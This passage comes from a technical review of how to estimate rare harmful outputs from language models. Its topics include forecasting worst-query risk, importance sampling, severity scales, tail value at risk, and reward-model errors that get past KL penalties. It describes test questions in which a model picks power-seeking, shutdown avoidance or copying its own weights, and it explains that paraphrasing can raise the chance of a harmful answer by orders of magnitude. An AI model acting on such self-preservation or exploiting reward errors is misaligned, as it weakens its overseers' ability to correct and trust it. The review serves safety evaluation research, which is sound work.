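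The comparison doesn't show that exponential tails fit better than normal ones in general. The baseline estimates its mean and standard deviation from all the test queries, while the straight-line fit uses only the top ten, so part of the advantage may come from ignoring ordinary queries. The two methods did about equally well on misaligned behavior averaged over random sets of questions.

The misaligned choices in the table come from multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying model weights elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and asked which of 100,000 prompts would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet most likely to pick the misaligned answer. The errors in worst-query risk are small partly because these probabilities were often high already. When no tested prompt raised the probability of a misaligned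 answer above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the average error was 0.19, versus 0.28 for the baseline.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose, on a fixed budget, between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing queries that would break a target. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing whichever option won more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

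### Measuring very small probabilities

The probability that a model outputs one particular sentence is easy to compute, but it is a poor estimate of the probability of harm, p, because the model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. To estimate p, researchers must sample outputs and judge them, which takes many samples when harmful outputs are rare. If p is one in 10,000, a set of 500 samples will contain no harmful output 95% of the time, and estimating p to within about 10% takes around a million samples.

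Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with sampling, using 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku and 100 to 500 outputs per query. They counted an output as harmful if it contained a keyword from the dangerous answer. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest value in the test. This is encouraging, but the largest deployment set had only 10,000 queries, and a refusal that mentioned the keyword would count as harmful.

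Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much risk evaluators can miss when they check only one output per query. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they first generated one output by always selecting the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 outputs at random.

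| Model | Requests with a harmful output, one output each | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these successes may be mistakes by the automated judge, since even rare false alarms add up over 10,000 outputs. If false alarms were equally common for all five models, they could account for at most the 17.9% seen with Olmo, so most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74% would be real. But false alarms may be more common for models that give vague answers instead of refusing outright.

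Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. Instead of sampling from the model under test, they sample from a less safe version of it, known as the proposal, which produces harmful outputs much more often. They then correct for the difference by giving each harmful output x a weight equal to its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the proposal. Harmless outputs count as zero. With k samples, the estimate is

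p ≈ (1/k) × the sum of P_tested(x)/P_proposal(x) over the harmful outputs.

Suppose harmful outputs make up half of the proposal's outputs but one in 10,000 of the tested model's, and each harmful output is 5,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the tested model. Out of 500 samples from the proposal, about 250 are harmful, and each has a weight of 1/5,000. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about one in 10,000, which is the correct rate, with a typical error of 4% or 5%.

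Real weights are much less even. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the tested model can, but a single run can still be far off. Suppose half the tested model's harmful probability lies in outputs that the proposal almost never produces. Most runs will miss those outputs and give an estimate about half the true value. Occasionally a run will include one, and its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high. Averaging any heavy-tailed quantity from a small sample has the same problem. Angell and colleagues therefore search for a proposal that produces harmful outputs often but otherwise stays close to the tested model.

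In the experiments, importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The advantage was larger for rarer behaviors. But estimates far below that level are hard to check because the reference values came from 10,000 direct samples. Even if 10 of those samples were harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't apply it to most commercial models.

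An earlier paper by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), studied the simpler problem of estimating how often a model's most probable next token is a particular rare one when the inputs come from an artificial distribution. Pernice and Aranguri report that importance sampling performed best there too. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), they instead measure how often blends of a model and a less safe variant comply with harmful requests, then extrapolate the trend to the original model.

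On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling and beat importance sampling. The comparison tested how well each method sorted requests, not how accurately it estimated exact probabilities. The researchers took requests that had produced no harmful response in 100 samples and tried to tell which would produce one in 100,000 samples.

### Rewording a query

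Angell and colleagues used their more efficient estimates to study how much wording affects the probability of a harmful answer. They had Grok-3, a language model from xAI, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the most harmful paraphrase.

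Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, because it favors estimates that are too high by chance, but direct sampling confirmed most of the effect. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 samples per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases. A test that uses one wording per request can therefore miss most of the requests that the model will answer harmfully when phrased differently.

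Angell and colleagues then tried to predict the risk from paraphrases outside the test set. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and found that it gave reliable predictions for the other 70%.

This task is much easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The second group of queries was only 2.3 times the size of the first. The random split also put paraphrases of the same request in both groups. The chance that a given request had none of its 25 paraphrases in the first group is about 0.01%, so almost every request in the second group had already appeared in the first with different wording. Because the method uses observed frequencies instead of an extrapolated tail, it gives a probability of zero for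 anything worse than the worst tested query. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with the straight-line forecast, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests the same for a different estimation method.

### When the forecast fails

The slope is noisy because it is estimated from only ten points. Even if the scores have an exactly exponential tail, the best possible estimate from the ten top scores has a standard error of about a third of the slope. In the worked example, the score rises by about 2.1 between 100 and 100,000 queries, so an error of that size moves the forecast score by 0.7 in either direction. The forecast for the worst query could then be as low as 0.7% or as high as 29%, when the true value is 8%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and suggest adding uncertainty estimates to the forecasts.

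Schwarzer and Niekum show that these noisy estimates also tend to be too high. The usual way of assigning survival probabilities to the top scores treats them as slightly less rare than they are on average, which makes the fitted scores climb too fast. This upward bias is consistent with the low share of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found.

A more dangerous error occurs when the test contains no example of the kind of query that causes the worst failures. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that the model handles badly. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of a million queries will include about 100. If the test includes none, the fitted line describes only the other queries, and no method based only on those can be expected to predict the failures, even if it fits more points or uses a more flexible tail.

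Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They took prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tried, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was typically too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no consistent trend by model size.

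That is a harsh test of the method, because the test sets had just 44 prompts and reporting each model's worst deployment size makes the errors look larger. With so few prompts, the ten highest scores were almost a quarter of the sample, too large a share to represent the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum examined five scores on WildChat, using 5,000 test prompts and a tenfold extrapolation, and the forecasts were too high on average for four of them. For a similar offensive-word score, the average error went from too low with 1,000 test prompts to too high with 25,000. They suggest that some scores approach a ceiling, which the straight line overshoots. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the forecast will overestimate the risk, or correct it by a fixed factor.

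They propose fixing this by training the model until its worst failures fall on the line. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model cut the squared forecast error to about a third. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, so the trained model needs checking with other measurements.

All these forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum broke this assumption in a game where users try to extract a password. When they tested only on the mildest type of prompt, the typical error rose from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. Real attackers change their queries when a model refuses, and users find new applications. Jones and colleagues didn't test either kind of change.

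Pernice and Aranguri also object that the power law may reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset more than how the model behaves. This doesn't matter for a forecast about prompts from the same source, but it means the slope depends on the prompts as well as the model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, found a similar dependence on prompts for a different behavior, responses that run on far too long or repeat themselves. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on prompts they generated from several artificial distributions. The estimated probabilities varied substantially with the distribution, and the researchers advise against reading them as rates to expect in deployment.

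The largest gap is in scale. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requires six. Each added order of magnitude brings in rarer kinds of query and more chance that the trend departs from a straight line, although they argue that the extra distance is small on a logarithmic plot. Nobody can check the forecast before release without running the billion queries. They also suggest updating it after release as real queries arrive. This would keep the extrapolation short and the query distribution current, but it would not warn of a kind of query that no one has yet sent.

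## How severe harmful and false outputs are

A heavy tail in severity, more than one in failure frequency, could make a pass rate a poor guide to actual harm. Two studies from 2026 measured how severity varies across a model's outputs. *ERRORQUAKE* reports that models with the same error rate often differ in how quickly their errors become rarer as severity rises. In a study of toxic text, Zhou found that estimates of tail shape added no reliable information beyond the average score and the average of the worst outputs.

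### Scoring false answers from 0 to 4

For *ERRORQUAKE*, Jason Wang put 10,000 factual questions in eight subjects to 21 models with downloadable weights. AI judges scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 in half-point steps. On this scale, a wrong middle name is a 1, the wrong year for a major event is a 2, citing the wrong law is a 3, and inventing a statute or court case is a 4. For each model, Wang then fitted the line

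log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m,

where N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. If b is 1, errors of at least 3 are a tenth as common as errors of at least 2. A smaller b means that errors thin out more slowly. The line covers only errors above a cut-off, which a fitting procedure chose separately for each model. The estimate of b is 0.434/(d + 0.25), where d is the average distance of those errors above the cut-off.

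The main result is that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models have error rates within 5 percentage points of each other but slopes whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. In the leading example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both gave wrong answers to 58.6% of questions, but their slopes were 0.655 and 1.122. Wang recommends reporting the slope, b, alongside every error rate.

### What the slopes miss

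The counts behind this example don't support it. They come from a run of about 4,000 questions, scaled up to a million.

| Severity of at least | DeepSeek-V3.2 (b = 0.655), errors per million | Ministral-14B (b = 1.122), errors per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 587,000 | 586,000 |
| 1.5 | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.0 | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |
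| 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek and Ministral made the same number of errors of severity 3 or more (17 each in the actual run), and Ministral made more at 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3.5, although DeepSeek's much smaller slope implies that it should have more of the severe errors. The slopes differ because the procedure chose a cut-off of 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral. In both models, the number of errors falls slowly at low severities and faster at high ones, so a line through all the errors is flatter than a line through the worst ones. Recalculating from the counts with a shared cut-off of 2.5 gives slopes of 0.93 and 1.12, a gap about equal to its standard error. With a shared cut-off of 1.5, the slopes are 0.81 and 0.80.

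Models with similar error rates and slopes can still differ in how many severe errors they make. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B have error rates of 60.7% and 59.2% and slopes of 1.00 and 1.05, but Llama made 39 errors of severity 3 or more, while Qwen made 13. The slope measures how fast errors become rarer above the cut-off, not how many errors reach it.

The broader claim that an error rate can hide differences in severity still holds. Wang directly compared the counts of errors of severity 3 or more and found significant differences in 58 pairs of models with similar error rates, even after correcting for the number of pairs tested. With the same cut-off for all models, set anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, between 22 and 38 pairs still had clearly different slopes.

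In the full run of 10,000 questions, Gemma-3-4B made 371 errors of severity 3 or more and Mistral-Small-24B made 41, although their error rates were nearly equal (55.8% and 56.4%). This ninefold gap is less reliable because the second of the two AI judges assigned to each answer often failed on small models' answers, and because Gemma's results changed a lot between runs. In the run of 4,000 questions, Gemma's measured error rate was only 39%, but it made severe errors about 18 times as often as Mistral. Mistral's error rate was almost the same in both runs.

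The figure of 85 pairs is hard to check. Wang attributes it to scores agreed by human raters. The AI judges' scores gave a better-documented figure of only 31, out of about 120 pairs with similar error rates. The only human study the paper describes in detail covers 519 answers from 15 models, and about 35 answers per model is too few to estimate slopes precisely. The paper also mentions 186,521 human-scored answers, but the appendix it cites for them contains only results from AI judges.

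### How far to trust the scores

Agreement between the AI judges was low. Their intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.37 for a single judge and 0.55 for the average of two. For the three human raters, it was 0.66 for a single rater and 0.85 for the average of all three. The human and AI scores still ranked the models' slopes similarly (rank correlation 0.89), so the judges' scoring errors matter less for ranking models than for counting severe errors.

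In a manual audit of 340 answers that judges had scored 2, a third should have scored 0 or 0.5. In a separate pilot of 100 answers, the judges gave a 3 or higher to every answer that a person rated that high, but people agreed with only 22% of the judges' ratings in that range. If this is typical, the true number of severe errors is less than a quarter of the number in the table.

Errors of this kind can also distort comparisons, because judges tend to go wrong on particular kinds of content. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) gives an example with yes-or-no judgments. According to human labels, an automated jailbreak method worked about equally often on Llama-2 (4.2%) and Llama-3 (5.0%). One AI judge put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, and another at 3.5% and 7.7%. The first judge made Llama-3 look safer because it missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful answers, nearly all of them fake news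 or fake reviews. The second made Llama-2 look safer because it counted 32 of Llama-3's refusals as harmful.

Wang calls the severity distributions heavy-tailed, meaning that they fall more slowly than an exponential within the scale. A stretched exponential fitted the errors best for 13 models, a truncated power law for four, an ordinary exponential for four, and a pure power law for none. A stretched exponential can fall either faster or slower than an ordinary one, so a good fit is not evidence of a heavy tail. The counts mostly suggest that the distributions fall faster than an exponential. DeepSeek's errors become 4 times rarer between severity 0.5 and 1.5, 14 times rarer between 1.5 and 2.5, and 22 times rarer between 2.5 and 3.5, whereas under an exponential the factor would stay the same. In all 21 models, the drop from 1.5 to 2.5 is steeper than the drop from 0.5 to 1.5.

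How severity appears to change with model size also depends on the cut-off. Among 14 models that use all their parameters for every word, larger ones had smaller slopes under the default cut-offs (a rank correlation of −0.56) and larger slopes when every cut-off was 1.5 (+0.84). Errors of severity 3 or more made up 16% of all errors for Gemma-3-4B, 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.1% for Seed-OSS-36B, which doesn't fit Wang's interpretation that larger models make fewer small slips but a higher share of severe errors. The judging problems with small models may exaggerate the Gemma figure, however.

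Wang also tested whether small errors predict large ones, using errors on easy questions to forecast how many errors of severity 3 or more each model would make on hard questions. The forecast was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number for only four of the 21 models, and too low for the other 17. The slopes were about the same for easy and hard questions (0.92 and 0.96 on average), but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. That increase can't be estimated from the slope on easy questions, just as the forecasts in the previous section can't account for a kind of query missing from the test.

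Finally, the ranking of slopes depends on how finely the scale is graded. Merging its nine levels into five produced a ranking almost unrelated to the original (a rank correlation of 0.16). The finding that severe errors tend to be inventions rather than slips of memory also follows partly from the scale's design, which reserves scores of 3.5 and 4 for inventions.

### Peaks over threshold

Zhou asked whether two models could have the same average toxicity, and the same average over their most toxic tenth of outputs, but still differ in the shape of the tail. Each of four open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that may lead a model to produce toxic text. The Detoxify classifier then scored each completion from 0 to 1 for the estimated probability that it was toxic.

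The standard way to measure tail shape is known as peaks over threshold. An analyst picks a high threshold, discards every score below it, and looks at the excesses, the amounts by which the remaining scores exceed it. For most common distributions, the excesses approach one family of curves as the threshold rises, the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the size of a typical excess and ξ is the shape parameter. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The shape makes a huge difference far out in the tail. With σ = 1, the chance that an excess is larger than 10 is 2.8% when ξ = 0.5 and 0.005% when ξ = 0. When ξ = −0.5, it is zero, because no excess can be larger than 2.

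*ERRORQUAKE* estimates its slopes with a simple version of this method that fixes ξ at zero. Estimating ξ as well takes much more data. Raising the threshold excludes more of the ordinary scores that don't follow the formula, but leaves fewer scores to fit.

### Three false positives

Zhou set out a series of checks in advance, and they caught three results that would otherwise have looked like discoveries.

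One apparent effect of adding random noise to a model's inputs came from having too few extreme scores. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, the noise raised the estimate of ξ for Qwen2.5-3B from 0.69 to 0.97. Only the top 5% of scores counted as extreme, which left 100 per condition. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n for n extremes, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, nearly as large as the difference itself. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot data had passed a test of fit to the generalized Pareto distribution, so passing such a test doesn't show that an estimate of ξ is precise.

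Another false positive came from the upper limit on the scores. In the full runs, the top 5% of scores gave ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. A tail that heavy has an infinite mean or comes close to it, which is impossible for a score that can't exceed 1. For Mistral-Nemo, one of the four models, the top 1% gave ξ of about −1, a tail with a hard limit, because 14% of those scores were clustered above 0.9. After the logit transformation, which removes the limit, the top 1% gave ξ between −0.18 and 0 for the four models.

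The heavy tail appeared because most completions score close to zero. In the pilot, Qwen's average score was 0.3%, and the worst tenth averaged 2%. The highest scores can therefore rise by a factor of 50 or more before they reach 1, and their distribution can look like a power law over that range. For small scores, the logit is almost the same as the logarithm, so taking logits turns a power law into an exponential. If the logits have an exponential tail, the odds of toxicity, s/(1 − s), follow a power law. Nothing in the data makes either scale truer, so Zhou goes too far in calling the light tail on the logit scale the true one.

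The last false positive depended on the choice of threshold. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1% of logit scores. At the top 3%, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B appeared to differ by 0.14, with no overlap between their confidence intervals. No pair showed such a difference at any other threshold. Qwen's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.17 across thresholds, so a researcher who reported only the top 3% would have presented noise as a difference between the models.

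The negative result is weak. Only this pair had similar enough averages and worst tenths for a fair comparison, and its final estimates differed by 0.095. Those estimates came from the top 1% of 30,000 scores, which is 300 scores, fewer than the 500 extremes that Zhou had set as a minimum. With 300, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.23. The study therefore doesn't show that the tails have the same shape. It is more useful for its warnings about method than for its conclusion about the models.

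A second scoring method failed earlier in the process. Zhou scored each completion by how improbable it was under another language model, and the extreme scores didn't fit the generalized Pareto distribution for any model tested. The highest scores belonged to fragments of computer code, website boilerplate and other odd text, and there is little reason to expect such a mixture to follow a single curve.

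### How many extremes are enough

The standard error gives a rule for how many extremes a comparison needs. To detect a difference Δξ between two models 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs at least

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²

extremes, where ξ is their typical shape. For a difference of 0.1 when ξ is near zero, this comes to about 1,570 per model, or 31,400 prompts if the top 5% count as extreme. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number. In simulations, the stricter test that Zhou used needed a true difference of about 0.15 to reach the same 80%.

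Heavier tails need more data because the number of extremes required grows with (1 + ξ)². Two of the power laws in the first section have tail exponents of 1.5 and 1.2, and their worst 1% of events carry 22% and 46% of the total. Their shape parameters are 0.67 and 0.83, so telling them apart takes about 1,730 extremes per model. If the extremes are the worst 5% of failures, each model needs about 35,000 failures, and a model that passes 99.9% of its tests would have to answer about 35 million queries to produce them. An ordinary safety test of a good model therefore can't determine the tail exponent of harm, even if the harm of each failure could be measured perfectly.

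Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of an extreme response in steps instead of fitting a tail. They estimate the chance that a response passes a moderate severity threshold, then the chance of passing a higher threshold among responses that passed the first, and so on. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of an extreme response. For example, three steps with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in 1,000, and each step needs only enough prompts to measure a 10% chance. The result still depends on the artificial prompts they start from and on a severity score that is meaningful at its highest values.

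### How much harm a point stands for

Suppose every extra point of severity multiplies harm by k. An error of severity m then does harm k^m, and the number of errors that do at least harm h falls as h^(−α), where

α = b / log₁₀ k.

The table applies this to the two published slopes, assuming for the moment that the lines continue forever.

| Harm per extra point | Tail exponent at b = 0.655 | Tail exponent at b = 1.122 |
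|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 3 times | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 times | 0.66 | 1.1 |
| 100 times | 0.33 | 0.56 |

If each point of severity means ten times the harm, the heavier tail has an exponent below 1 and therefore an infinite mean, while the lighter tail has a finite mean. If each point means three times the harm, both means are finite, and only the heavier tail has an infinite variance. The mean becomes infinite when each point multiplies harm by at least 4.5 for the heavier tail and at least 13 for the lighter one. If each point adds a fixed amount of harm instead, neither tail follows a power law. *ERRORQUAKE* says that errors can differ in their consequences by orders of magnitude, but nobody has measured how much more harm an invented court case does than a wrong date.

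The toxicity scores measure harm even less directly, because they reflect how confident a classifier is that a text is toxic. Among Mistral-Nemo's completions, a violent fictional threat, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument between passengers all scored within 0.003 of one another. A confident classifier gives nearly the same score to mildly and extremely toxic text. Converting the scores to the logit scale spreads them out, but they still don't measure harm.

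A scale that stops at 4 cannot show an unbounded tail. Even if each additional point means ten times as much harm, the highest score represents only about 3,200 times the harm of the mildest error. An invented statute that wastes a lawyer's afternoon and one that helps send someone to prison both get a 4. The data don't show how much harm varies among errors scored 4, and that variation could include most of the total harm.

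The top of the severity scale matters even when hardly any answers reach it. Neither DeepSeek-V3.2 nor Ministral-14B made an error of severity 4 in about 4,000 questions. One such error would have raised DeepSeek's total harm by about 14% if each additional point of severity means ten times the harm, or multiplied it by 3.5 if each point means 100 times the harm.

Tying the points on a severity scale to real quantities would let an analyst convert scores into amounts that can be added together. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* scores the impact of national risks from 0 to 5, with reference levels for deaths, casualties and economic cost. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, a "moderate" cyber-attack means up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

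A severity scale with an open-ended top level would hide the largest differences in harm. In the expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), catastrophic harm includes anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a loss of $200 billion and one of $20 trillion fall in the same category. Ratings of real events, such as the five levels in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, have similar limits.

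Some scales combine how bad a harm could be with how likely it is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, uses such a scale to grade unsafe answers on four levels. A "high" grade can therefore mean a moderate harm that is likely or a severe one, and the grades don't convert into amounts of harm. They can still show whether failures got milder. In OpenAI's experiments, models trained to give safe partial answers produced fewer unsafe answers than models trained to refuse, and their unsafe answers were less severe.

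Error counts at each severity threshold can sometimes show which model did more harm, even if we don't know how much harm each point stands for. Ministral made at least as many errors as DeepSeek at every threshold in the earlier table, apart from differences of less than 0.2%. By those counts it did more harm, provided that a higher score never means less harm. If each extra point means ten times the harm, Ministral's total is about a third larger, even though its published slope implies the lighter tail. Comparing the slopes would therefore put the two models in the wrong order, although there are so few errors at the top that sampling error could change this result.

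### Comparing models by their worst outputs

Tail value at risk (TVaR) is the average of the worst given share of outcomes. An evaluator can calculate it without estimating the tail's shape (ξ), by sorting the scores and averaging, say, the worst 5%. Zhou advises reporting the mean, TVaR and ξ together, but prefers TVaR when ξ adds nothing. TVaR is calculated only from the outputs in the test, so it doesn't account for worse outputs that the test missed.

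Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, proposed comparing models by TVaR at every share, from the worst fraction of a percent up to all outputs. If one model does better at every share, it has what economists call second-order stochastic dominance over the other, and anyone who dislikes risk should prefer it. Its expected harm is no higher than the other model's under any conversion from severity scores to harm in which each extra point adds at least as much harm as the point before. This includes conversions in which each point multiplies harm by 3, 10 or 100, so an evaluator can sometimes rank two models without knowing the factor.

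A lower TVaR at a single share of outputs doesn't guarantee less harm on average. Suppose the worst 1% of Model C's outputs all score 2, while 90% of Model D's worst 1% score 1 and the other 10% score 4. TVaR at 1% is 2 for C and 1.3 for D, so D looks safer. But if an error of severity 1 does 10 units of harm and each additional point multiplies the harm by ten, these outputs do an average of 100 units of harm for C and 1,009 for D. TVaR at 0.1% would have shown that D's worst errors are more severe, since it is 2 for C and 4 for D.

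Nitsure and colleagues applied their method to 12 language models' responses to 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic measures of quality combined into one score. The mean win rate, the usual leaderboard method, measures how often a model beats the others but not by how much. It ranked Flan-T5, an older Google model, fifth or sixth, depending on how they combined the measures, while comparing TVaR at all shares ranked it last. ChatGLM rose from fourth to second on the combined score, and Open Assistant stayed first.

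Flan-T5's drop in rank is weaker evidence for TVaR than it seems. On the combined score, a simpler method that compares whole distributions percentile by percentile had already moved it from sixth to 11th. Most of the drop came from replacing the win rate, and only the further drop from 11th came from emphasizing bad outputs. The models were also being tested on following instructions, where a bad score means a poor answer but not necessarily a harmful one.

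Nitsure and colleagues compared the toxicity of five models' outputs on about 20,000 prompts, half of them toxic, with ten completions per prompt. Over all the prompts, the TVaR comparison, which emphasizes bad outputs, gave the same ranking as the percentile comparison. The classifier's input mattered more. On toxic prompts, Llama 2 70B ranked fourth when the classifier scored only the completion and first when it scored the prompt and completion together.

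A newer study, *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), uses TVaR as its main measure, under the name conditional value at risk. The study tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable facts, and the researchers combined the scores into one measure of risk. The table shows five of the models. The last column is the share of a model's total risk that comes from its worst 5% of prompts, which is 5% of the TVaR divided by the mean.

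| Model | Mean risk | TVaR, worst 5% | Share of total in worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

The results published by Abhishek and colleagues don't support their argument that averages hide large differences in the worst outputs, or the more than twofold differences they report between models with similar averages. Ranking all 11 models by TVaR instead of the mean swaps only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose TVaRs differ by 8%. The means also vary more than the TVaRs, by a factor of about 14 compared with 5. The average would have worked almost as well as TVaR for choosing between these models.

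The last column matters more for evaluation. Under an exponential distribution, the worst 5% of prompts would account for 20% of the total, which is about the share for the riskiest model. For the safest model, the worst 5% (45 of the 901 prompts) account for more than half. If this pattern holds for newer models, a few prompts will account for a growing share of the remaining risk as the average improves, and a test will need more prompts to measure even the average well.

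These shares depend on the scale, and Abhishek and colleagues say that their scores show only the order of severity, not amounts of harm. They converted a combined score H between 0 and 1 to −log(1 − H), which spreads out the values near 1. On the original scale, the TVaRs of 10 of the 11 models lie between 0.96 and 1, so the differences between them nearly disappear. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, which may have helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 come first.

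Developers can also use TVaR in training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one model whose level of caution users can adjust by choosing what share of bad outcomes it should guard against. How to choose that share for a given use remains unsolved. Evaluators face the same choice, and the size of the test limits their options. With 901 prompts, TVaR for the worst 5% is an average over 45 answers, while for the worst 0.1% it is based on a single answer.

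## Errors in the reward models used for training

Heavy tails can also cause problems during training. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The reward model's error is the difference between an answer's score and its true quality, and training can raise scores by increasing the error instead of the quality. Developers therefore usually penalize the language model for diverging from its original version, since the reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on.

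The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all answers x of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x and P(x) is the probability that the trained model does. Its unit is the nat, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. Training then maximizes the average score minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

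*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely. If the scores of the original model's answers are heavy-tailed, some trained model can reach any average score, however high, with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. If true quality is light-tailed, so small a divergence can hardly change its average, so the trained model can have an enormous average score and be no better than the original. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that whether pursuing a measure harms the goal depends on the tail of the gap between the two.

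### How rare errors get past the penalty

Suppose training takes the one in a million answers with the largest errors and raises their combined probability to 1%. If it changes nothing else about the relative probabilities of answers, the KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

This penalty is the same however large the errors are, but the gain in average score depends on how heavy their tail is. If errors follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the largest one in a million are all above 13.8 and average 14.8, so the change adds about 0.14 to the average score. If they follow a power law with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, the largest one in a million are all above 10,000 and average 30,000, so the change adds about 300.

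Under the power law, the same gain in average score requires less change to the model when it comes from rarer answers. The table shows how much change is needed to raise the average score by 100.

| Answers made more common | New probability | KL cost |
|---|---|---|
| Top one in a million | 0.33% | 0.024 nats |
| Top one in a billion | 0.0033% | 0.0003 nats |
| Top one in a trillion | 0.000033% | 0.000004 nats |

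Under the exponential distribution, adding 100 costs at least 95 nats by any method, and 0.082 nats can never add more than 0.46.

The general proof follows the same steps. Raising the probability that the error X exceeds a high value t to c/t adds roughly c or more to the average score and at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(X > t)) to the penalty, where P(X > t) is the original probability. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the logarithm equals t, so the added penalty stays near c. For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the added penalty shrinks to zero as t increases. The penalty therefore fails even for lognormal errors, which have finite variance.

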